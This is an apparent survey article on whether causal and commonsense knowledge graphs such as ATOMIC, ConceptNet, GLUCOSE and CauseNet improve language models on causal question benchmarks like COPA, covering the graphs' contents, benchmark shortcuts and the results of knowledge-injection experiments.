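# Whether commonsense and causal knowledge graphs improve language models' answers to cause-and-effect questions

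## Cause-and-effect questions and how language models are tested on them

A causal question asks for the cause or the effect of something, or whether one thing could cause another. A typical example from the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) test begins "The man lost his balance on the ladder" and asks what happened as a result. The two possible answers are that he fell off the ladder or that he climbed up it. COPA has 1,000 two-choice questions about everyday causes and effects. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) used the test in a competition between computer programs.

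Both answers are possible, and the sentence strictly implies neither. The wording doesn't help, since "ladder" appears in both answers. To pick the fall for the right reason, a language model has to know that a person on a ladder is off the ground, that someone who loses balance up there tends to fall, and that climbing takes balance. Human readers fill all this in without noticing. Gordon and colleagues say readers also wonder how high up the man was and whether he was drunk. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024) calls this everyday sense of what causes what "commonsense causality" and stresses how uncertain it is. Smoking leads to lung cancer, for example, yet some heavy smokers never get it. COPA therefore asks for the more plausible answer.

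Sometimes the missing fact is small enough to write down. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) uses a COPA question about bananas that ripened, where the right effect (we ate them, not squeezed them) depends on one link between ripeness and being edible. A knowledge graph stores such facts as triples, each linking two things or events by a named relation, as in (factory, causes, pollution). Graphs such as ATOMIC and CauseNet together hold millions of triples, and researchers have hoped that a model with access to them would answer more causal questions correctly.

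### Three tasks that papers run together

*Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) divides the task of finding causal statements in text into detecting that a passage contains causal information, marking the words for the cause and the effect, and identifying the relation between them. Data for this task is plentiful. *UniCausal* (Tan, Zuo and Ng, 2022) merged six collections into 58,720 examples for the detection step alone. The task depends much less on knowledge of the world than on knowledge of English, because phrases such as "due to" and "as a result" often signal a causal statement. The statement does not have to be true. *CALM-Bench* (Dalal, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2023) gives the example that butter is the leading cause of factory deaths, which is false but still a well-formed causal claim. This matters for any graph built from causal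 statements extracted from text. One maintenance report may blame a pump failure on an overheated motor and another may deny it, and Hagen and colleagues stress that deciding between them takes further evidence.

Judging whether X could cause Y takes knowledge, since the model sees only the pair. *Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning* (Blübaum and Heindorf, 2023) studies the yes-or-no form, called the binary causal question. *CausalBERT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses several sets of pairs. The largest has 1,730 word pairs, and half of them are causal, such as "vaccine" and "fever", while pairs such as "aliens" and "space" are not. The usual score on such sets is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of causal pairs that get a "yes"). If half the pairs are causal, a program that always answers "yes" still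 gets an F1 of 66.7%, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. Four of the five older methods listed in *CausalBERT* score exactly 66.7% on a set about business risks.

Questions that depend on an unstated causal fact, such as those in the standard COPA test, are harder still. Dalal and colleagues describe three steps for answering them: identify the concepts, link them to background knowledge, and reason over the knowledge retrieved. In their example, the air in a city got worse, and the model must choose whether the cause was factories raising their output or factories shutting down. The triple (factory, causes, pollution) is necessary but not sufficient, because both answers mention factories. The model must also infer that a shutdown would have cleaned the air. A good score at spotting causal sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model can do this task, even though many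 graphs are built by spotting such sentences.

### How models are trained and tested

Pre-training is a model's first training, in which it predicts hidden or following words in a large body of text. It needs no human labels because the text already contains the right answers. Any causal knowledge in an ordinary model is a by-product of this training. For example, after enough sentences about people and ladders, "fell" becomes a more likely continuation than "sang". Continued pre-training applies the same process to new text, such as text made from a knowledge graph. The natural comparison is then with the untreated model, which is the same language model without the graph knowledge.

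Masked-word prediction is a pre-training method used for BERT and RoBERTa, two models that are small by today's standards and appear in many of the experiments on causal graphs. Some words in a passage are hidden, and the model uses the text on both sides of each gap to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the hidden word. The penalty is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 3.0 at *p* = 0.05. The method suits graphs because it works on any sentence, and a template can turn a triple into a sentence, which is called verbalisation. If "pollution" is hidden in "Factories cause pollution", the model has to learn the fact to fill the gap. BERT, unlike RoBERTa, was also trained to judge whether one sentence plausibly follows another.

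Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model on labelled examples of the task. For COPA, *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) pairs the opening sentence (the premise) with each of the two answers and always puts the presumed cause first. This order is the model's only indication of whether the answer should be a cause or an effect. The model condenses each pair into a vector *z*, a final layer computes a score *y* = *w*·*z* + *b*, and the model picks the answer with the higher score. Training adjusts *w*, *b* and all of the model's own weights, some 340 million in BERT-large, using just 500 questions, so results vary between runs. Over three runs that differed only in their random starting point, BERT-large averaged 76.5% with a spread of 2.7 points, and RoBERTa-large averaged 87.7% with a spread of 0.9.

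In a zero-shot test, a model does a task without having trained on examples of it. BERT can attempt COPA this way by using its built-in ability to predict which sentence follows which, and Kavumba and colleagues measured 66.4% for the smaller version and 65.0% for the larger. Newer models can be tested with only a written instruction. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that asks for every cause-effect pair in a sentence and gives no solved examples. Zero-shot scores are valuable because the model cannot pick up habits from a test's own training questions. However, some tests described as zero-shot closely resemble the model's earlier training. Li and colleagues use COPA as a zero-shot test after training their model to rank true cause-effect pairs above false ones, which is very close to the COPA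 task.

### The tests

COPA originally had no training data, only 500 development questions and 500 test questions, and later researchers fine-tuned models on the development questions. Its creators replaced the 26 questions on which two human raters disagreed, and people score 99%. Programs from 2011 and 2012, which mostly counted how often words occur near each other in large collections of text, scored 58.8% to 65.4%. By 2023, Dalal and colleagues considered COPA solved for the largest models.

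The test half has only 500 questions, so a model whose true accuracy is 75% can score anywhere from about 71% to 79% by luck alone. A gain of one or two points in a single run is therefore little evidence of improvement. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, and Gordon's official page for the test, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, provides a program for doing this. Even so, the 3.6-point difference between 65.4% and 61.8% in the early results was not statistically significant.

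*WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of "what if" questions about natural processes. Crowdworkers drew a small diagram of influences for each paragraph, with a plus sign where one change promotes another and a minus sign where it prevents or reduces it. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the answer. For example, harder wind makes bigger waves and bigger waves cause more erosion, so harder wind causes more erosion. The model receives the paragraph but not the diagram, and must choose between the proposed effect, its opposite and no effect. The 17,108 questions about changes that the paragraph does not mention, such as a storm, are the most relevant to the study of outside knowledge. In the test set, fine-tuned BERT answered 56.1% of these questions correctly, compared with 79.7% of those about changes the paragraph does mention.

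*Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduces CosmosQA, a set of questions about blog posts on people's lives. The posts imply the answers but do not state them, for example why a writer needs someone else to tie their shoes (a physical disability). CosmosQA is only partly a causal test. In a sample of 500 questions, 27.2% concerned the causes or effects of an event, 16.0% people's motives and 23.8% facts of the situation, so a higher score could come from improvement on any of these.

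The questions in *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) are similar to COPA's, but there are twenty times as many and more of them are about science. People wrote them by taking a general statement and adding a cause and an effect that it explains. For "Copper is a good thermal conductor", the cause is that a man heats a copper block in his hand, and the effect is that his fingers burn. Because the questions are based on general facts, a knowledge graph that stores such facts should help models answer them. Fine-tuned models of that time scored about 70% to 75%.

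The Yahoo-based CausalQA set differs from the other tests. (A much larger collection of web questions is also called CausalQA.) For *Creating Causal Embeddings for Question Answering with Minimal Supervision*, Sharp, Surdeanu and colleagues (2016) took "What causes ..." questions from Yahoo! Answers. The model must pick the reply that the site's users voted best from at least four candidates, and 7.7 on average. Votes are a poor measure of correctness. When Sharp and colleagues inspected 20 of their system's errors, the reply it had chosen was as good as the top-voted one, or better, in 70% of cases. Twenty is a small sample, but scores near 100% are unrealistic on this test, and a low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks causal knowledge.

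| Test | Questions | Format | Chance level | Human score | Model score with part of the input withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 1,000 | two options | 50% | 99% | 59.6% (no premise) |
| WIQA | 40,695 | paragraph, three options | 33% | 96.3% | 62.4% (no paragraph) |
| CosmosQA | 35,588 | blog passage, four options | 25% | 94% | 40.3% (answers only) |
| e-CARE | 21,324 | two options | 50% | 92% | 56.4% (no premise) |
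| CausalQA (Yahoo) | 3,031 | four or more replies | 16.4% | not measured | not measured |

### Word cues and the harder versions of COPA

The last column of the table gives reason for caution about reading COPA scores as a measure of causal knowledge. Without the premise, a model should do no better than chance. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the answers alone, and it still reached 59.6%, a modest gain of about ten points over guessing. They traced this gain to words that appear unevenly in right and wrong answers. In the training half, 85 questions have "the" in only one of the two answers, and that answer is wrong about 61% of the time. A model can therefore improve its score a little by avoiding answers with "the", without knowing anything about causes and effects.

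To see how much fine-tuned models rely on such cues, they split the test half in two. The easy subset holds the 190 questions that the premise-blind model got right in all three of its runs, and the hard subset holds the other 310. BERT-large scored 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones. The best of the older word-counting methods scored 75.3% and 69.0%, so most of BERT-large's gain came from the easy subset. RoBERTa-large did far better on the hard questions, at 85.3%, though its 91.6% on the easy ones suggests that it also used the cues a little. The split is rough, because random guessing in three independent runs would get about 62 of the 500 questions right every time, so some "easy" questions probably contain no cue. Still, an improvement that appears only in the easy subset is suspect because it may come from the cues.

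Balanced COPA, by Kavumba and colleagues, removes the cue by pairing each of the 500 training questions with a new one that has the same two answers but a premise that makes the formerly wrong answer right. If a stain came out of a shirt, the cause is that someone bleached it, not that someone patched it. If the shirt no longer has a hole, the cause is that someone patched it. Each answer is now right for one question and wrong for the other, so counting words no longer helps a model. BERT-large trained this way scored 74.7% on the easy questions and 74.4% on the hard ones. Its advantage on the easy questions had nearly disappeared and its score on the hard ones was slightly higher than before, which suggests that it could learn some of the real task once the shortcut was gone.

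Cues can also come from the match between premise and answer. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa averages 78% on COPA even when the words inside each answer are in random order. A model can therefore do well on COPA without working out who did what to whom. It may still need some causal knowledge, since a scrambled sentence about dropping a hammer on a foot still goes with a broken toe, and that association is causal knowledge of a sort.

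BCOPA-CE, from 2021, tests whether models choose the answer closest in topic and ignore whether the question is about a cause or an effect. It takes the 500 premises in COPA's test half and gives each one a true cause and a true effect as the two options. For the premise that the accident was my fault, the cause is that I had been absent-minded and the effect is that I felt guilty. Each premise appears once with each question, making 1,000 questions. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer both times, so it scores exactly 50%. Fine-tuned BERT-large scored 69.5% on ordinary COPA and 51.5% on BCOPA-CE in the same experiments. RoBERTa-large fell from 86.3% to 73.0%. Training it on Balanced COPA lowered its BCOPA-CE score further, to 69.2%, apparently because correcting one shortcut strengthened another.

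### What researchers disagree about

Some researchers add causal knowledge to a model's weights by training it further on triples written out as text or on pairs of causes and effects, an approach generally called knowledge injection. Others prefer retrieval, in which they look up facts in a graph when a question comes in and give them to the model with the question. This also leaves a record of what the answer is based on.

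Sceptics accept that scores go up but doubt that the graph is the cause. The gains might come from extra training of any kind, practice with the question format, or better use of the word cues. An experiment can rule this out only if it compares the model with one given the same amount of training on other text, rather than with an untreated model. Sceptics also doubt that graphs help models trained on vastly more text than BERT. BERT may well have lacked facts that a graph could supply, but these models may have already learned most of them, so training on the graph or looking facts up in it would add little.

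## What ATOMIC, CauseNet and similar resources contain

A knowledge graph can supply only the facts it contains. Its builders either ask people to write down what they know or extract causal statements from existing text. People can state facts that are too obvious to print, but collecting these is slow and expensive. Existing text is plentiful, but writers leave out what every reader already knows. *CauseNet* (Heindorf et al., 2020) gives the example of Wikipedia's article on free fall, which doesn't explicitly state that gravity causes objects to fall.

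### ATOMIC: if-then statements about people

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built the *ATOMIC* graph by crowdsourcing, or paying many people online to do small tasks. They first collected 24,313 short event descriptions from stories, books, Wiktionary idioms and Google's counts of common phrases. They replaced the people in each description with placeholders, as in "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", so that one entry covers anybody. Workers then answered questions about each event in their own words, such as what PersonX probably wants to do next. Up to three workers answered each question, and each could give up to four answers, because one event can have many causes and effects. For example, somebody who drinks coffee may have brewed it or bought it.

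The answers fall under nine relations. An "x" at the start of a relation's name stands for PersonX and an "o" for other people.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why PersonX does it | calls the police: wants to report a crime |
| xNeed | what PersonX has to do first | calls the police: needs to dial 911 |
| xEffect | what happens to PersonX | calls the police: starts to panic |
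| xWant | what PersonX wants to do next | calls the police: wants to explain everything |
| xReact | how PersonX feels | pays a compliment: feels good |
| oEffect | what happens to others | pays a compliment: PersonY smiles |
| oWant | what others want to do next | calls the police: others want to send officers |
| oReact | how others feel | calls the police: others feel worried |
| xAttr | how PersonX comes across | calls the police: lawful |

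ATOMIC contains 877,108 triples. About one in six uses the relation xAttr, which describes a person rather than a cause or an effect. The graph has 309,515 distinct phrases, but workers answered questions about the causes and effects of only the 24,313 base events. Some of the phrases are feelings or character traits, and only 47,356 appear more than once, so most connect to a single event and nothing else. Other workers checked a random sample of the answers and judged 86.2% valid, ranging from 78% for character traits to 95% for PersonX's feelings.

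*GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh et al., 2020) makes two criticisms of ATOMIC. The first is that ATOMIC mixes up different situations. For "PersonX arrives the next day", the intentions include going on vacation and attending a reunion, and the effects include relaxing and meeting friends, but nothing links the vacation to the relaxing or the reunion to the friends. The second is that ATOMIC covers only people. A flood or a power cut has no PersonX, so ATOMIC has no place for its causes and effects.

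### ATOMIC 2020: objects and events as well

Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, extended the graph to 1,331,113 triples and 23 relations, using new crowdsourced answers and a selected part of ConceptNet, an older graph. The relations form three groups:

- The social group keeps ATOMIC's nine relations and has 923,657 triples, or 69% of the total.
- The physical group has seven relations and 208,316 triples. They cover what an object is for, where to find it, its parts and its properties, and what living things can do, want and do not want. One triple records that bread is useful for making french toast.
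- The event group has seven relations and 199,140 triples. Four of them cover what comes before or after an event, the steps within it, and words that could fill a blank in its description. The other three are Causes, xReason (someone walks because the car has broken down) and HinderedBy (an allergy to cats stops someone from adopting one).

The Causes relation in ATOMIC 2020 has only 376 triples, compared with 106,658 for HinderedBy. Most of the resource's causal content is therefore still in the social relations, so training a model on ATOMIC mostly teaches it about motives, feelings and reactions.

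To compare accuracy, Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 triples from each of several graphs and had three workers rate each triple. The workers accepted 91.3% of the triples from ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% from ATOMIC and 88.6% from ConceptNet, and the difference between the two versions of ATOMIC was not statistically significant. This standard is lenient because "sometimes or likely true" counted as acceptance, and most of the accepted social triples got that rating. In ATOMIC 2020, xEffect had the lowest score of the nine social relations, at 80.8%, which is a weakness for causal questions because many of them ask what happened to someone as a result.

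### ConceptNet and GLUCOSE

*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a general graph with more than 21 million triples in many languages. Volunteers and players of online games supplied much of its everyday knowledge, but 18.1 million triples come from Wiktionary and mostly concern words. Causes is one of 36 relations, and Heindorf and colleagues counted only 21,485 causal triples in English. The entries are short and can be odd. Li and colleagues took about 22,000 pairs from the Causes relation for CausalBERT and quote one in which "a big game" causes "watch television". A word's different meanings usually share one entry, as with "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb. Even so, workers in the comparison by Hwang and colleagues accepted 90% of the Causes triples.

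GLUCOSE is an attempt to add the context that ATOMIC lacks. Mostafazadeh and colleagues gave workers five-sentence stories with vocabulary suitable for children aged five to eight, and asked them to explain one sentence at a time. Five of the ten kinds of explanation concern what led to the situation in the sentence (an event, a motive, a location, a possession or some other condition), and the other five concern what it led to. Workers wrote each explanation twice, once about the story and once as a general rule. In a story about a boy who swerves on his bike to avoid a car, the specific statement is that he wants safety and so turns his bike. The general rule is that someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous. *CIS²* (2022) reproduces a simpler entry, in which waking up late causes or enables Fred to miss his bus.

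The dataset has about 670,000 statements, half specific and half general, based on 4,881 stories. Workers had to pass a test first, and experts reviewed their submissions, but there is no accuracy figure for the whole set. "Causes" and "enables" share one label because workers could not reliably tell them apart. In samples of the two most common kinds of explanation, about a third of the cases only linked events that were already in the story.

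### CauseNet: causal claims from the web

Heindorf and colleagues wanted far more causal triples than crowdsourcing could provide. They built CauseNet in seven steps:

1. They started with eight well-known cause-effect pairs, including smoking and cancer, and earthquake and tsunami.
2. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both halves of a pair and recorded the grammatical pattern that connects them. "Smoking causes cancer", for instance, gives the pattern "*cause* causes *effect*".
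3. They used the patterns to find new pairs, and the best new pairs to find more patterns. Pairs that many different patterns could find ranked highest, and so did patterns that many different pairs led to. Two rounds produced 53 patterns.
4. They applied the patterns to ClueWeb12, a collection of 733 million English web pages from 2012, and to the text of Wikipedia.
5. A small trained model marked where each cause and effect begins and ends. This matters because cutting "lack of exercise" down to "exercise" would reverse the meaning. The model's F1 on test sentences was only 65%.
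6. They added causes and effects from Wikipedia's lists and fact boxes. The box on lung cancer lists smoking as a risk factor, which gives (tobacco smoking, mayCause, lung cancer). This step supplied fewer than 20,000 triples.
7. They removed words such as "the" from the ends of phrases, ignored capital letters and merged phrases that were then identical.

The full graph has 11,609,890 triples, over 500 times as many as the English causal part of ConceptNet. It has 12.2 million distinct phrases, so each phrase appears in fewer than two triples on average. Many triples come from scientific, medical and legal websites, and thousands come from the US financial regulator's site. The web pages date from 2012, so the graph has little about later events.

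Heindorf and colleagues checked samples of 100 triples by hand and estimated that 83% of the full graph's triples matched what the source text stated. Their samples from separate parts of the graph suggest a slightly lower figure. Triples that only one pattern had found on the web, which make up most of the graph, were right 74% of the time. The average across the parts, weighted by size, is about 75%, though with samples this small the difference from 83% could be chance. The high-precision version keeps the 197,806 triples that at least two different patterns had found, less than 2% of the total, and its measured precision is 96%. Dalal, Arcan and Buitelaar (2021), in *Enhancing Multiple-Choice Question Answering with Causal Knowledge*, describe this version as manually checked, but its triples were selected automatically.

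Precision here measures whether a text contains the claim, not whether the claim is true, which is why Heindorf and colleagues call the entries "claimed" causal relations. CauseNet includes the false claim that vaccination causes autism, and a perfect extraction program would include it too. Some patterns also capture associations, which need not be causal. Two of the five most productive patterns rely on the words "associated with", and each produced well over half a million triples. Heindorf and colleagues excluded sentences with common negations such as "not", but a sentence about people who are sceptical that humans cause global warming can still produce a triple in which humans cause global warming.

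### CausalBank and Causals

CausalBank applies similar methods to whole clauses. Li, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Generation of Cause and Effect*, searched a very large web collection for expressions such as "because", "led to" and "as a result of", and stored the text on either side as a cause and an effect. "I am very sad because I lost my phone" yields a pair. They obtained 314 million pairs, and in a sample of 1,000 sentences 95% expressed a meaningful causal relation. Clauses keep details that noun phrases lose, such as who did what. But CausalBank is a list of pairs and not a graph, because nothing connects clauses that describe the same event in different words. The expressions also include "prevent ... from", and a pair from such a sentence has the wrong meaning because the word "prevent" is not stored.

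The newest resource is a graph built from news reports, first released publicly in October 2026. In *Causals*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) used language models to find events, companies, commodities and other items in the reports, along with the relationships between them. Their software then merged different names for the same thing. The public release has 369,184 items and 1,272,418 links. Unlike CauseNet, it includes named companies, recent events, and practical connections such as who supplies whom and which route a commodity travels.

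Only 15,707 of its links (1.2%) are explicit causal claims, though, and more than half only record that a report mentions something. In about 95% of the causal claims, both the cause and the effect are events, whose names the public release leaves out. A user can see that one event caused another, but has to work out what the events were from the companies and places involved. Most of these claims therefore cannot be turned into sentences as released. Lin and colleagues also have no estimate of how many of the extracted statements are correct.

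### How the resources compare

| Resource | Source | Size | Kind of cause and effect | Accuracy | Fields covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | crowdworkers | 877,108 triples | people's actions, motives and feelings | 86.2% valid | everyday social life |
| ATOMIC 2020 | ATOMIC, new crowdsourcing, part of ConceptNet | 1,331,113 triples | the same, plus objects, hindrances and order of events | 91.3% accepted | everyday social and physical life |
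| ConceptNet (English causal part) | mainly volunteers and games | 21,485 triples | words and short phrases | 90.0% of Causes triples accepted | everyday life |
| GLUCOSE | crowdworkers explaining stories | about 670,000 statements | short sentences, specific and general | not measured for the whole set | simple everyday stories |
| CauseNet, full | web pages and Wikipedia | 11,609,890 triples | noun phrases | 83% correctly extracted | broad, especially science, health and law |
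| CauseNet, high-precision | the same | 197,806 triples | noun phrases | 96% correctly extracted | the same |
| CausalBank | web pages | 314 million pairs | clauses | 95% express a causal relation | anything on the web |
| Causals | news reports | 1,272,418 links, of which 15,707 are causal claims | news events | not measured | companies, commodities, markets and other news |

The accuracy figures in the table are not directly comparable, because raters judged whether statements in ATOMIC and ConceptNet were plausible but whether CauseNet's claims appeared in the source text. The 96% for CauseNet's smaller version therefore does not show that its claims are true more often than those in ATOMIC 2020, which scored 91.3%.

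The resources also overlap very little. Hwang and colleagues found only 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples in ConceptNet, though their method required nearly the same wording and so missed facts that the two graphs express differently. Mostafazadeh and colleagues used a much looser comparison to look for GLUCOSE's rules in ATOMIC, and still found at most 7.8% of the rules of any one kind. An experiment that finds no benefit from one graph is therefore weak evidence about the others.

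### Two questions and where their answers could be

Dalal and colleagues list three CauseNet triples relevant to the COPA question about factories and a city's worsening air, which link factories to pollution, factories to air pollution, and production to pollution. The production triple is the most useful because the two answers differ in production. None of ATOMIC's nine relations can express a fact about factories and air, but the Causes relation in ConceptNet or ATOMIC 2020 could, and so could CausalBank. ATOMIC is better suited to the COPA question about the man on the ladder, since an entry for "PersonX loses balance" could have "falls" under xEffect. CauseNet could contain this fact only if a web page had stated it using nouns, as in "loss of balance causes falls."

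Medical questions need a different kind of source from ATOMIC and GLUCOSE, which crowdworkers wrote about everyday events. For the question "Does pneumonia cause anemia?", Blübaum and Heindorf find a path through CauseNet from pneumonia to sepsis to kidney failure to anemia. Each link comes with the sentence and web address it was taken from, so a reader can check it, but joining separate claims into a chain can introduce new errors. Some researchers have built separate graphs for medicine and finance.

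Heindorf and colleagues tested how often CauseNet, the largest causal graph of its time, contains the fact needed to answer a real question. They used 2,169 questions of the form "can A cause B" that people had typed into the search engine Bing. The correct answer was "yes" for 1,829 of them, and CauseNet had a matching triple for 487 of those, or 27%. ConceptNet had a matching triple for only one. The test required exactly the same wording, so the true coverage of both graphs is somewhat higher.

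### What a bare triple leaves out

A triple such as (smoking, mayCause, lung cancer) doesn't show how strong the effect is. CauseNet uses the same relation for near-certain effects and rare ones. Some graphs attach a number to each triple, but it measures something other than the strength of the effect. ConceptNet's weights are closer to a measure of reliability, which is why Hwang and colleagues discarded triples with low weights. CauseNet counts the different patterns that a triple was extracted with. The highest count, 38, belongs to (accident, mayCause, death), although most accidents are not fatal.

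The graphs also mostly leave out the conditions under which a cause has its effect. Heindorf and colleagues point out that an artery can cause a stroke only if it is blocked, which a link between "artery" and "stroke" cannot express. In an example from Lin and colleagues, trouble at a supplier stops a factory only if the factory needs the part, has too few in stock and cannot find a substitute. GLUCOSE can include some conditions in its general rules, such as "something that is dangerous", and the HinderedBy relation in ATOMIC 2020 lists possible obstacles. CauseNet, the largest of the graphs, records neither conditions nor obstacles.

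CauseNet also does not distinguish causes that increase something from causes that reduce it. This is a serious gap for WIQA, where the model has to say whether a change leads to more or less of something. Knowing that rain affects erosion is not enough to choose between those answers.

These resources contain almost no information about time. Smoking takes decades to cause cancer, whereas poison can kill within minutes, but the triples look the same. ATOMIC separates what comes before an event from what comes after, without recording how long either takes. Causals includes dates, but only 21% of its links have one for when the relationship held, and standard software cannot parse roughly one in seven of those dates.

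Finally, a triple does not show whether its claim is true. In the Bing test, CauseNet had a matching triple for 53 of the 340 questions whose correct answer was "no" (16%), compared with 27% of the "yes" questions, so a match made "yes" only modestly more likely. A missing triple is also poor evidence for "no", because CauseNet has no negative statements and does not distinguish false links from those its extraction patterns missed.

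## The case for training on commonsense graphs

The case for graph training starts from the fact that writers leave out what every reader knows. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that writers focus instead on the unusual parts of a situation, so a model that simply memorises which words occur together gets a skewed view of the world. Researchers call this tendency reporting bias, and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces it to the ordinary conversational rule of saying no more than the listener needs.

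*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that text almost never mentions impossible events, so models correctly treat them as very unlikely. Telling likely events from unlikely ones, as COPA requires, is harder because of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to skip likely events and discuss unlikely ones at length.

Supporters of graph training think a graph can supply obvious knowledge that models lack if its builders pay people to write it down. Hwang and colleagues chose the relations in ATOMIC 2020 to favour knowledge that they expected language models to lack. They then gave models the first item and relation of a triple and had them write the second item. Human raters judged 36.6% of the answers from GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, plausible before it trained on the graph and 72.5% afterwards. BART, a model with about 400 million parameters, reached 84.5% after the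 same training. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, reached 73.0% after seeing only a few examples. The contrast was greatest for obstacles (the HinderedBy relation), where raters judged 1.3% of answers plausible from GPT2-XL without graph training and 85% from BART with it.

None of the events in this test appeared as first items in the training triples, so the trained models must have drawn on what they had already learned about those events from ordinary text. Hwang and colleagues therefore suggest that training on the graph may mainly teach a model to express knowledge it already has. The graph would then serve more as a set of solved examples than as a source of missing facts, though their scores are consistent with either role.

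### From triples to training text

Hosseini, Broniatowski and Diab (2021), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Cause-Effect Relation Classification*, tried the idea on causal questions. They used continued pre-training, with no change to the model's design, in four steps:

1. They took the training and development parts of ATOMIC 2020, about 1.18 million triples, and removed duplicates, triples whose second item was "none", and triples with a blank in them. One of the discarded triples says that a person who "affords another ___" seems useful, which makes little sense without the missing word. This left 782,848 triples: 483,461 social, 177,706 physical and 121,681 about events.
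2. They verbalised the triples with the template that comes with each relation, and replaced PersonX with a name. The triple (PersonX accidentally fell, xEffect, PersonX breaks an arm) became "Tracy accidentally fell. As a result, Tracy breaks an arm."
3. They ran the sentences through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar and spelling checker. Nobody rewrote sentences by hand.
4. They continued the masked-word training of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on these sentences for up to ten passes, and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out sentences.

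They also trained separate copies of both models on about 70,000 sentences made from GLUCOSE, the collection of explanations of children's stories.

The rule for hiding words comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. A program picks 15% of the tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The mix is there because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model. The loss is the average penalty over the picked tokens:

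L = −(1/|M|) · Σ log p(wᵢ | s), summed over every position i in M

Here M is the set of picked positions, wᵢ is the original token at position i, and s is the sentence after the replacements.

Tracy's sentence has 13 tokens if each word counts as one, so the program picks about two. Suppose it hides "breaks" and "arm", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.25. The penalties are 2.30 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.84. Training then adjusts the weights to make both words more likely. If their probabilities rise to 0.40 and 0.60, the loss falls to 0.71. The easiest way for the model to reach that loss is to link an accidental fall with a broken arm.

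Many other picks teach the model less. If the program hides "result" and the second "Tracy", the model can fill the gaps by knowing the template and copying the name. Only four of the 13 tokens express the fact ("accidentally", "fell", "breaks" and "arm"), and two random picks miss all four 46% of the time. A good part of the training therefore goes into learning the templates.

### Results on causal tests

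Hosseini and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on COPA's development questions and tested it on the test half. The table gives average accuracy over eight runs with different random seeds. The easy and hard columns use the split by Kavumba and colleagues.

| Model | COPA | Easy | Hard | BCOPA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, untreated | 75.5% | 84.7% | 69.8% | 51.5% |
| with all ATOMIC 2020 triples | 79.1% | 90.6% | 72.1% | 53.5% |
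| with event triples only | 79.1% | 88.6% | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| with GLUCOSE | 79.9% | 89.1% | 74.2% | 54.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, untreated | 74.1% | 80.5% | 70.2% | 56.5% |
| with all ATOMIC 2020 triples | 83.9% | 87.5% | 81.7% | 61.8% |
| with event triples only | 84.9% | 90.7% | 81.3% | 64.2% |
| with GLUCOSE | 85.7% | 89.6% | 83.3% | 66.1% |

Every model trained on a graph scores higher in every column than the same model without that training. The results on the hard subset are the most encouraging for supporters, because word cues help less there. RoBERTa gained 13.1 points on the hard questions with GLUCOSE and 9.1 on the easy ones, so better use of the cues is unlikely to be the main explanation. The evidence from BERT is weaker, because with all the ATOMIC triples it gained 5.9 points on the easy questions and only 2.3 on the hard ones.

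Untreated BERT's scores had a spread of about 7 points across the eight runs, which leaves its average uncertain by about 2.5 points, so luck could account for much of a 3.6-point gain. RoBERTa's gains of 10 to 12 points are too large for luck to explain much of them. However, untreated RoBERTa's scores had a spread of about 11 points, compared with 2 or 3 after graph training, which suggests that some untreated runs barely learned the task. Devlin and colleagues had the same problem fine-tuning BERT-large on small datasets, so they restarted several times and kept the best run. Some of RoBERTa's gain may therefore come from steadier fine-tuning, especially since untreated RoBERTa-large had averaged 87.7% in Kavumba and colleagues' tests.

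The third test was the Temporal and Causal Reasoning (TCR) dataset, in which a model must identify how two marked events in a passage are causally related. In one example, a death toll climbs after a car bomb explodes. Because the passage provides context, this task depends less on outside knowledge than COPA does. BERT-large scored 79.1% without graph training, 80.9% with ATOMIC and 83.9% with GLUCOSE. Hosseini, Broniatowski and Diab (2022) presented a shorter version of the paper at a workshop under the same title. In that version, the same model scored 75.0% without graph training and 91.0% with ATOMIC, averaged over four seeds. Since the gain from ATOMIC is 16 points in one version and under 2 in the other, these results are poor evidence of how much the graph helps on TCR.

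### Why the event triples were enough

BERT scored the same on COPA after training on the 121,681 event triples as after training on all 782,848 triples, and RoBERTa scored slightly higher with the event triples alone. Hosseini and colleagues suggest this is because event triples describe how events affect each other, which is what COPA tests, and because they are longer than average, so the model has more context around each hidden word.

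The first reason needs some qualification, because the models learned mainly from obstacles and sequences of events. More than half of the event triples in ATOMIC 2020 are about obstacles, about 46,000 more record which event comes before or after another, and hardly any state a cause directly. Obstacles are relevant to causal questions, since an allergy to cats explains why someone has no cat, but few COPA questions are about something that failed to happen.

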